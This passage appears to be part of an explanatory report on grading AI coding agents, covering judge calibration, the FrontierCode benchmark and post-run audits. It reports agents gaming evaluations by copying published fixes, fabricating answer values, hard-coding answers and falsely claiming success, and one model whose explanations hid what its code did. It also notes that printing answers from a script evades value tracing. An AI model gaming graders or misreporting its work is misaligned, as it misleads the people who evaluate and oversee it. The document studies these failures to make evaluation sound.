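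Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with experts' scores, and the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But it was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient. Correcting a score for such errors requires separate false-positive and true-positive rates.

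### Correcting a pass rate

In the opening example, a grader that passed 95% of right work and 10% of wrong work turned a true success rate of 30% into a score of 35.5%. An evaluator who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

= (0.355 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.30.

Evaluators have to estimate the two rates from a sample, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the measured error rate is p and the sample contains n items, the 95% margin is roughly

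1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an error rate of 10% measured on 50 items, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The grader's real false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, which would put the corrected score anywhere from 36% down to 23%. That range is wider than the error the evaluator was trying to correct. Cutting the margin to 4 points takes about 200 items.

All of these items have to be wrong attempts, because a false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that the grader marks as right. Experts would need to grade about 70 of this agent's attempts to find 50 wrong ones. They would also need a separate sample of right attempts to measure the true-positive rate.

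The formula can also produce impossible answers. On harder tasks, where the same agent truly solved 5% and scored 14.25%, an estimated false-positive rate of 18% would give a corrected score of about −5%. A negative result means the measured rates do not fit the work being graded, because the sample used to measure them was either too small or drawn from a different kind of work.

The margin formula assumes that the items are independent. PaperBench's test has many criteria but only five papers, and a judge that misreads one file may get dozens of related criteria wrong. The test therefore provides less evidence than the same number of independent criteria would.

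### When experts disagree

These calculations treat the experts' verdicts as correct. In GDPval, OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, and they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly inconsistent, accepting only 68% of human-written fixes that their projects had already merged.

Researchers often treat the agreement between experts as a ceiling for a model grader. A simple calculation shows that a grader could exceed it. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and no ties, and that two experts each find the right answer with probability a and make independent mistakes. They agree with probability

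a² + (1 − a)².

On these assumptions, if two experts agree 70.8% of the time, as in GDPval, each expert is right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with an individual expert about 82% of the time, well above 70.8%. OpenAI's grader, with 65.7% agreement, would be right about 74% of the time, so the five-point gap in agreement would mean a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

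The assumptions are optimistic. Experts may share blind spots, or they may have different tastes, in which case there is no single right answer. Still, the calculation shows that disagreement among experts limits how much can be learned about a grader from their individual verdicts, because when a grader and an expert disagree, either may be wrong. On the same assumptions, having three experts judge each item and taking the majority would raise accuracy from 82% to about 92%, at three times the cost.

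Several studies report both kinds of agreement. *PRBench* (2025) compared judges with two experts who checked answers to 101 professional tasks against a rubric. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people and a judge decide whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two clinically trained experts rate AI emotional support on qualities including how well it "endorsed" the user.

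| Study | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Agreement, ties count half | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *PRBench*, o4-mini as judge | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *What Users Cannot See*, "endorse" only | Kappa | 0.63–0.65 | 0.40 |

*What Users Cannot See* warns against reading the last row as evidence that judges outperform experts. It compared the judges with the average of the two experts' ratings, which removes some of each expert's individual error. The kappa between the experts also had a wide 95% interval, from 0.04 to 0.64. *PRBench* makes a fairer comparison because it measured each judge against each expert separately. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse, at 0.54.

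Judges do not always match experts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, found that judges' agreement with people was at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. RAND, a research organisation, reported in 2026 that existing judges are often biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

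Better grading questions can reduce disagreement before anyone compares a judge with experts. In *ResearchRubrics*, replacing a three-level scale with yes-or-no criteria raised agreement between judges and people by about 20 points. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking the grading instructions for common gaps before experts first use them, so that experts don't spend expensive hours discovering that they read a sentence differently. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for scientific assistants, first had an expert grade five practice cases, then reworded the rubric wherever the scores differed from those the researchers expected. Only one expert graded the 80 test cases, so the results cannot show how much a second expert would have disagreed.

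*SoK* (2026), a review of automatic graders of legal answers, finds that writing a rubric for the specific task improves agreement with human graders more than anything else. It also finds that researchers have often tested automatic graders only lightly. The review argues that agreement is not enough, because the law requires examiners to apply a stated standard and give reasons. An automatic grader could match examiners' marks by rewarding length or polish and still fail that requirement.

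### Consistency and accuracy

Experts sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, but a model judge can apply one standard to every answer. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict each time on 99.2% of the 510 criteria.

This is an advantage when ranking agents. If a judge passes a fixed share of correct work and a smaller fixed share of incorrect work, whichever agent produced it, a better agent will always have a higher expected score. Even a lenient judge can therefore rank agents correctly, while switching between a strict expert and a lenient one could rank them incorrectly.

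But a judge may not treat every agent alike, as OpenAI's grader illustrates. A consistent judge may also be applying the wrong standard. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics without expert labels. They found the parts of each rubric on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them. On a set of text summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale similar to kappa, but their agreement with expert ratings barely changed (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' preregistered criteria.

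Consistency can even be a weakness in training, because an agent can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Calibration on work that was optimised for the grader

Calibration usually measures error rates on ordinary work, and those rates need not hold once an agent has learned what the grader accepts. In the opening example, training taught the agent a trick that got half of its wrong work accepted. Its true success rate fell to 20%, while its score rose to 59%. Applying the old error rates to the new score gives

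(0.59 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.58.

The corrected figure is almost three times the true figure, and it looks more trustworthy than the raw score because someone has calibrated it. The formula gives the correct figure, 20%, when it uses the false-positive rate measured on the trained agent's own work, which is 50%.

Real judges have had the same problem. The judge that approved blank answers agreed well with people on ordinary answers, so comparing its grades with experts' grades on those answers would not have revealed the flaw. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the weak judge's error rate rose as training went on.

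An agent may adapt to its grader even if no developer intends it, as o3 appears to have done in the training run described earlier. OpenAI notes that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so transcripts do not reliably show when a grader's measured agreement with experts no longer holds. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and it did. The announcement does not say what supplied the reward or who judged the improvement. If the automated grader did either, its 65.7% agreement with experts on earlier models' work would be weak evidence that the improvement was real.

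The remedy is to have experts grade the agent's current work. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes close. Its researchers took 100 attempts from ten checkpoints between steps 20 and 200 of a training run and graded 664 rubric items. The judge that had supplied the reward agreed with them on 89.3% of items (kappa 0.76). This is better evidence than a test on work from before training. However, the graders were two of the paper's own authors, and a combined figure can hide a decline towards the end. Each checkpoint contributed only about 66 items, so the margin of error at any one checkpoint would be about 7 percentage points.

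An evaluator with a fresh sample does not need the old error rates at all. Experts can grade some of the current agent's passes and some of its failures:

true rate = pass rate × share of passes that are right + failure rate × share of failures that are right.

For the trained agent, experts would find that the work was correct in about 32% of passes and 2% of failures, so the estimated share of correct work is 0.59 × 0.32 + 0.41 × 0.02, or about 20%. The sample must be random within both the passes and the failures, and the estimate applies only to that agent on those tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of 109 minutes and $86 for an expert's first review of a GDPval deliverable, so reviewing 100 would cost about $8,600, which is affordable before a major release but not after every training step.

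Developers can also look for such work before training produces it, by telling an agent to fool the judge, as BenchJack did with exact checks, and having experts grade whatever the judge accepts. Starace and colleagues call for this kind of test. It shows how badly a judge can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

Experts' error rates can change in the same way. A report optimised to look convincing may persuade a professional who has an hour to read it, just as the simulated robot hand persuaded people who saw it from one angle. GDPval's experts judged appearance as well as accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout. When work may have been optimised to persuade, experts need the source files and enough time to check the calculations. Code should check any figure that has a single right value.

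## FrontierCode: maintainers' judgement written into tests and rubrics

Having experts grade every model's work costs too much, so FrontierCode, a coding benchmark released in June 2026, collects their standards in advance. Its developer is Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create 150 tasks and wrote down what would make them accept or refuse a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The graders then apply those standards to every attempt. METR's maintainers had reviewed finished fixes and rejected about half of those that passed SWE-bench's tests. FrontierCode is meant to predict such verdicts without having maintainers review each attempt.

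More than 20 developers took part and spent over 40 hours on each task, at least 6,000 hours in all. By comparison, the main expert review for the repaired SWE-Bench Pro took about two hours per task.

The maintainers chose the tasks by hand from chains of several pull requests or freeform requests. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, as a human contributor would, and has to infer what else the maintainer wants. Short instructions are realistic, but they make unfair rejections more likely, because a grader may enforce a requirement that the agent wasn't told about.

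### Six kinds of check

| Check | How it works | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | The grader adds the maintainer's tests to the project, runs them and removes them | Changes that do not solve the problem |
| Commands | The grader runs the project's build, formatting and similar checks, which must finish without an error | Broken existing code, careless formatting |
| Reversed tests | The grader runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail | Tests that would not notice the bug |
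| Scope limits | The grader checks which files changed and by how much | Unnecessary edits |
| Adapted tests | A language model fits the tests to the agent's solution before the grader runs them | Rejecting a valid solution over a name or a phrase |
| Model judge | A language model scores the change against a written criterion, and the score must reach a threshold | Code that is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions |

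Reversed tests apply an idea from SWE-bench to the tests that agents write. The grader runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail. On the login job described earlier, an agent might add a test that logs in with the correct password. That test passes on both the old and the new code, so it would not catch the bug if it came back. But a test can also fail on the old code for the wrong reason, such as calling a function that the agent has just created and that doesn't exist there. A test that always fails would also pass this check, unless the grader runs the agent's tests on the fixed code too.

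Scope limits can specify which files an agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and can cap the number of changed lines or files. When a limit depends on meaning, such as keeping a change inside one function, a model judge reads the edit. A list of permitted files would also catch the kind of extra configuration file that can falsify results on SWE-bench Verified. Limits that are too tight, however, will reject good solutions that organise the code differently.

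Adapted tests address the fault in SWE-bench's pylint task, whose tests required a function name the task never stated. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a language model to change the test to match the name the agent chose, and can also change the agent's program to fit the test. The test is still an exact check, but it now depends on an inexact edit, which could remove a real requirement or repair a fault in the agent's code, as the Qwen team's early verifier agents sometimes did. Lu and colleagues give no error rate for mutagent. Restricting its edits to names and messages, and saving each one for review, would reduce the risk.

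### Blockers and the zero score

Every criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A maintainer would refuse a change that fails a blocker. Most blockers concern correctness, but some concern speed or scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other attempt's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

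Suppose the login task has three blockers worth 70 points in total, a readability criterion worth 20 and a type-safety criterion worth 10. A fix that passes all three blockers and is type-safe but hard to read scores 80. A well-written fix that still accepts a missing password scores zero because it fails a blocker.

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. On June 30, Cognition (2026) announced that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of tasks, with a pass rate of 57.6%. Its passing attempts therefore averaged about 93%, and nearly all the points it lost were from attempts that failed a blocker.

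A mistake in a blocker does much more harm than the same mistake in a non-blocker, which lowers the score by only a few points. If a task has ten blockers and each wrongly rejects 2% of good work, independently of the others, the task rejects about 18% of good work.

### Is the LOG_WARNING blocker fair?

The announcement describes in detail one task from jsonschema, a C++ project whose code prints warnings in many places. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs normally use for error messages.

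One blocker requires the agent to send each multi-line warning through a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line that way and printed the rest directly to standard error. The attempt fails even though the user sees the same text.

The difference would matter if someone later changed the function, for example to write warnings to a file. The first line of each of these messages would then go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. Preventing such inconsistencies is a good reason to have the function. The instructions also ask the agent to cover "all warning logs", and the later lines are plainly part of the warning.

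On the other hand, the instructions later describe the places to change as "warning: <message>" messages, and only the first line begins with that prefix. In an ordinary review, a maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix the problem in a few minutes, but FrontierCode gives the attempt a zero, the same score as a program that does not work.

The blocker seems a fair test of whether a maintainer would merge the change exactly as submitted, but the score of zero greatly exaggerates how much work is left. The rule behind the SWE-Bench Pro repair, that instructions must state any tested behaviour, would not settle this case because both versions currently behave the same.

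A better test would be to give the instructions to several experienced C++ programmers who have not seen the rubric. If many of them did what Opus did, the blocker would look more like one maintainer's preference than a shared standard. Lu and colleagues do not report how people score on the benchmark. Human scores could be well below 100%, since METR's maintainers also rejected many human fixes.

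Some FrontierCode tasks may also demand more than the maintainers did when they merged the original change. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's own change in 60% of the original benchmark's tasks. Cognition explains that its reviews often found unusual cases that the projects' code had mishandled. Correcting these makes the benchmark more rigorous and a memorised fix less useful to an agent.

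### How authors attack their own rubrics

Lu and colleagues consider rubrics harder to check than tests, because two correct solutions can deserve different scores. They need evidence that a rubric ranks better work above worse work and also rejects wrong work.

A task's author first writes down the reason for each criterion. The author then tries to pass with deliberately wrong or incomplete work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. On the login job, this might be a fix that handles only the exact input used in the tests. If it passes, the author tightens the criteria. Devin also looks for ways to cheat.

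Next, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. The two exercises are a manual version of the automated attack and repair used on KernelBench.

The author then writes four solutions of varying quality, meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. If a mediocre solution gets 95%, the weights are wrong or a criterion is missing. The scoring rule limits how fine these distinctions can be. In version 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt that clears every blocker scores at least 70%. No single attempt can score between zero and 70%, so a near miss gets the same zero as a hopeless failure.

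An experienced contributor leads each group of authors and reviews their tasks over several rounds. A Cognition researcher then reviews each task a final time with the leader and the author. Reviewers can send a task back at any stage, and most tasks went back more than once. Researchers also wrote their own solutions to a random selection of tasks to check whether the instructions were clear and the grading was fair.

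The process is thorough, but the same person writes the rubric, the cheats and the valid alternative. An author who missed a shortcut when writing the rubric may well miss it again when writing the cheats. Because the author knows the rubric, they will also tend to satisfy its unstated requirements in the valid alternative without noticing. The SWE-Bench Pro repair avoided this by giving each repaired task to an engineer who had not seen the answer. Cognition's researchers did something similar, but only for their random selection, and the announcement does not give the selection's size or the results.

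### The 81% claim

Lu and colleagues state FrontierCode's main accuracy claim in two ways. At the top of the announcement, they say its false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, they say it has 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications include false negatives as well as false positives.

Reducing wrong passes by 81% is not the same as reducing all errors by 81%. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10 attempts out of 100 and wrongly fails 20, for 30 errors in all. Reducing the wrong passes by 81% leaves about two, so the total falls to about 22, a reduction of only 27%. Both claims can hold only if wrong failures also fall by about 81% or are so rare that they hardly affect the total. The difference matters for a benchmark this strict because any grader can reduce wrong passes by rejecting more work.

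The announcement attributes the figure to an analysis of agents' attempts and charts both error rates for each benchmark. It does not state how many attempts the analysis covered, which models made them, or who decided which verdicts were wrong. The error rates also depend on what counted as wrong. If the reviewers judged SWE-Bench Pro's passes by whether a maintainer would merge them, they would have counted faults that its tests were never meant to catch.

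The comparison was also made before the October repair of SWE-Bench Pro. That repair mostly reduced unfair rejections, so FrontierCode's advantage in avoiding false negatives is probably smaller now, though its advantage in avoiding false positives may have changed little.

Cognition built the benchmark, carried out the comparison, and sells a coding model that the benchmark ranks. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes that model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation of the 81% figure, though it does not make the figure wrong. Independent confirmation is difficult because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them.

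Cognition lets other model developers use FrontierCode, and Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0 itself. Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's tasks, tests and rubrics, but with its own choice of model judge, GPT-6 Luna, and three attempts per task. Comparing the two companies' results can show whether a model's score depends on who runs the benchmark or which judge grades the quality criteria, but not whether the blockers are fair, because both companies use the same ones.

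*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. By that standard, Cognition has described its procedures well but published few of the results. It could release the number of attempts it reviewed, the reviewers' qualifications and the count of each kind of error without revealing any tasks.

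### Version 1.1 and unfair internet use

When Cognition announced Sonnet 5's score in June, it warned that upcoming adjustments might slightly change the rankings. FrontierCode 1.1 was in use by September. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a rule that allows legitimate internet use but forbids consulting sources that contain the solution. A run that breaks the rule scores zero.

The Qwen team also left its agents online, but blocked suspicious downloads as they happened. FrontierCode instead lets the agent work and checks the transcript for violations.

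In version 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis, a program scans each transcript for known signs of cheating. Some signs, such as opening the original pull request or downloading the project's own fix, lead directly to a score of zero. Weaker evidence, such as downloading from a copy of the project hosted elsewhere, sends a passing attempt to a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which can also set the score to zero. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports how often each agent loses a pass in this way. The scan cannot detect a fix that a model memorised in training.

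### Scores

The original benchmark had three nested sets of tasks: Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. These figures imply that it scored roughly 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The announcement gave the Diamond score the most prominence, which by itself makes the model look much less capable than it was across all 150 tasks. Version 1.1 reports only Main and Extended.

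Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. The table compares scores on Main in version 1.1 with scores on version 2.0.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
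| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Small differences in the first column mean little. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% can reach 10 points, although comparing two models on the same tasks is usually more precise. Cognition also runs each model at several levels of reasoning effort and reports the best average. This slightly favours models with more levels, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

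The models' scores are much further apart on version 2.0. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning correctness that an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the code. For example, an agent told about a bug in one place may also have to fix the same bug in similar code nearby. This requirement differs from the LOG_WARNING blocker because a user could run into the second bug today.

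More blockers also give the grader more chances to reject good work. In the earlier calculation, going from 10 blockers to 14 would raise the share of good work rejected from 18% to 25%. Lower scores on version 2.0 could therefore reflect harder tasks, unfair rejections or both, and Cognition has not published the error rates needed to distinguish these explanations.

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third to sixth among these eight, but its training does not seem to have fitted it to the older tasks. SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over. Cognition also reports a lead of 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, which a different organisation built, so the improvement does not seem to depend on Cognition's own rubrics.

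## Checking passes after the run: SWE-bench Pro, Agents' Last Exam and METR's tests

FrontierCode scans transcripts for downloaded fixes because its tests and rubrics cannot detect them. An agent that copies a project's own fix leaves the same code as one that works it out, so a grader that checks only the outcome gives both the same verdict. Stricter tests don't help, since the published fix passes those too. The transcript is usually the only record of how the agent got its answer.

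A programmer who wants a bug gone may be glad that the agent found and copied an existing fix. But most coding benchmarks are supposed to measure whether an agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and a pass that relies on a copied fix is not valid evidence of that ability.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI model read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, apparently one for each public task. The auditing model was given the task description and the transcript but not the test result, so it could not treat a pass as grounds for suspicion. It judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

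In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the copy of the project's history that came with the task and took the fix from a later commit. Sometimes the agent went looking because of something in its environment. In a task about the data tool jq, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed version of jq. That version already contained the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution.

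Cursor then closed both routes. It replaced each project's history with a single commit before the agent started and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. The table shows some of the scores before and after these changes.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard setup | Sealed setup | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
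| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The 63% is how often Opus 4.8 retrieved a fix, and the 14-point fall is roughly how much doing so had raised its score. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It dropped only to 73%, so the model apparently solved about three quarters of those tasks once it could no longer look up the answer.

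That estimate could be too high or too low. Blocking the network also removes documentation that an honest agent might use, which would make the fall too large. But a model can still use fixes it memorised in training, which would make the fall too small. Where a task's tests are broken, as OpenAI found for about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, a copied fix can pass when a good original one cannot.

Retrieval also distorts comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard setup but only 6.0 in the sealed one. Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.4 at its xhigh setting in the standard setup and 3.6 points behind it in the sealed one.

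Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Composer 2.5 is its own model, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench, over the public ones that the audit discredits. But Cursor also published that its own model had the largest gap in the study. The before-and-after scores are also stronger evidence than the 63%, because they come from the same tests in two environments, while the 63% depends on an auditor whose error rate Jain does not give.

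Rankings changed similarly when Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, locked the project history on its own benchmark. Grok 4.5, running at its highest setting in Cursor's software, fell from first place to eighth. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex had no contaminated runs even before the lock. The model developer Poolside first noticed a problem when the SWE-Bench Pro score of a training run jumped 20% over a weekend while its other benchmark scores did not. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin trace the jump to project history left in the task files. Comparing scores across benchmarks is an easy way to detect such shortcuts, but it works only if the shortcut does not exist on all of them.

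SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from the task environments, but Cursor used copies made before that change. The change doesn't stop agents from finding fixes on the public web, which was the larger problem in Cursor's audit.

### Four checks on a recorded pass

Cursor's auditor looked only for a known fix. Many professional tasks have no published fix, but an agent can still pass them without doing the work, for instance by writing down a plausible number it never calculated. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as pricing a stock option or annotating genetic variants, in which scripts compare the agent's output with an expert's reference answer.

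Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined passes on 108 of these tasks after the fact. Their system leaves the recorded score alone and reports beside it whether the pass survives four checks:

1. Re-grading runs the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output. A recorded pass has to come out as a pass.
2. Value tracing asks where each answer value came from. The system picks out the values that match the reference answer, then looks for them in the output of commands the agent ran and in the files and instructions it read. A correct value that appears in none of these, or that the agent copied when the task required a calculation, can count against the pass.
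3. The claim check compares the agent's final message with the re-graded result. A pass fails if the agent claimed verified success while the work had a concrete defect.
4. Repetition runs the same task five times. All valid runs must fall into the same band, which on this benchmark is pass, partial or fail.

GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks on a task that required it to annotate a clinical variant. Re-grading confirmed the score, and the agent's claim of success matched it. But value tracing marked the run as "gamed" because the credited answer appeared in the instructions, although the task required the agent to compute it. Five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. In an option-pricing task, by contrast, all 60 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's credited values came from executed commands or files it had read, and every repeat got full marks.

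The system makes every decision by fixed rules and uses model votes only to label the evidence. GPT-5.5 votes three times on each uncertain label, and those votes can lead to a gamed verdict only if a majority agrees. This makes the verdicts easy to audit, but in value tracing, labelling is close to deciding, because a run is marked as gamed if two of the three votes call a value fabricated. Between 78% and 100% of each model's gamed verdicts on Agents' Last Exam depended on such votes.

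The researchers applied all four checks to 84 passes by five agents on Agents' Last Exam and to 180 passes by five agents on Terminal-Bench. The totals below are sums of the paper's figures for each agent, and a pass can fail more than one check.

| Result | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed value tracing | 31 | 19 |
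| Failed the claim check | 7 | 12 |
| Failed repetition | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

### Why 22.6% is not a cheating rate

The system marked 22 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, or 26%, as gamed, although 77.4% failed its checks. All 22 were among the 31 passes that failed value tracing. The other nine carried no finding of gaming, usually because the agent had left no values to trace. Of the 34 passes that failed re-grading, 10 came from tasks whose graders the researchers could not run offline, which was not the agent's fault.

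On Terminal-Bench, only two of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 passes cleared all four checks, the lowest share of any agent. Value tracing flagged none of the 19, but eleven failed because the agent did not pass the task every time.

Requiring an agent to pass repeatedly can also reject honest passes. On Terminal-Bench, the recorded run is the first of the five runs. If an honest agent has a 90% chance of passing each run, the other four will all pass only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). About a third of its recorded passes would therefore fail the check through ordinary variation.

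The check is also noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of repeats and on 46.0% of 50 of the same tasks in another. If those 50 had been chosen at random, about 13 would be expected to change bands, but 23 did. The check also tests only whether the repeats agree with each other, so the 19 trusted passes on Agents' Last Exam include a Gemini run that received full marks once and then scored zero five times. Requiring the repeats to match the recorded result would remove it.

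On Agents' Last Exam, re-grading and repetition alone reduced the 84 passes to 34, so about three quarters of the rejections needed no verdict from a judge. A model did label how serious each of the grader's requirements was, but it assigned no scores. Value tracing and the claim check, which use GPT-5.5 as a judge, removed 15 more. On Terminal-Bench, re-grading and repetition rejected 90 of the 180 passes, and the other two checks removed 14 more. The finding that agents fabricated answers depends much more on trusting GPT-5.5 than the rejection counts do.

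The researchers tested that finding by reading transcripts. On Agents' Last Exam, they confirmed all 14 gamed verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so false accusations seem rare. A gamed verdict means that the run contains no traceable calculation, not that the agent meant to cheat. Most of the values in these runs matched a reference the agent had never seen, which a pure guess would seldom do. The model may have remembered some of them or worked them out without writing anything down.

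To look for missed cases, the researchers planted the correct answer in runs that value tracing had cleared. The system caught 36 of the 38 planted answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of the 45 written by a script that the agent ran. An agent could therefore avoid detection by running a short program that prints the answer. Running the agent's script on changed inputs, as the KernelBench repairs do with kernels, should expose many such programs, because a fixed answer would stay the same.

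Value tracing is also a poor fit for Terminal-Bench, where much of the work is code and there are few answer values to trace. It does not cover code written only to pass the tests, the most common kind of exploit in the *Terminal Wrench* transcripts. The low gaming rates on Terminal-Bench, between 4.5% and 12.1% of tasks, are therefore little evidence of how often agents wrote such code.

In failed and partly successful runs on the 97 tasks with a grader that could run offline, the claim check found 17 false claims of success by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were overstatements with no concrete defect behind them. The researchers call a false report a lie whether or not the agent knew it was false.

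### Which detector catches what

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked three ways of detecting shortcuts against human review. It gave agents programming problems from an existing benchmark, LiveCodeBench, with easy opportunities to cheat, such as writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. A model judge was highly effective at detecting shortcuts in clear cases, and held-out tests, which the agent never sees, added very little.

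Gaming is hard to detect with held-out tests because they measure whether a program is correct, not how the agent produced it. A program with hard-coded answers fails them, but so does one with an ordinary bug. Checking for edits to test files is more specific, but it misses the many shortcuts that don't change those files. The table compares these methods with those used by Cursor and by Sediqin and colleagues.

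| Method | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Results on unseen cases | A copied fix, which passes them |
| Edit detection | Changes to the test files | Any shortcut that leaves them unchanged |
| Value tracing | The source of each answer value | A fixed value printed by a script |
| Sealed environment | The score without access to known answers | Memorised fixes and unknown leaks |
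| Model judge | The steps in the transcript | Ambiguous cases and steps it misreads |

A model judge covers the widest range of shortcuts, so large reviews tend to depend on one. The UK AISI uses a monitor that labels whole transcripts and individual actions. The institute revised it several times to reduce false accusations, then estimated how much cheating it misses by testing it on cases people had found by hand. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. The test is less informative about new kinds of cheating than about those people already recognise.

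People can misread transcripts too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a review of attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, the reviewer first thought the grader had a bug. Closer reading showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which hid what the code did. Comparing the explanation with the code can catch this, but it takes much longer than skimming.

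### How METR's estimate moved from 11 hours to 270

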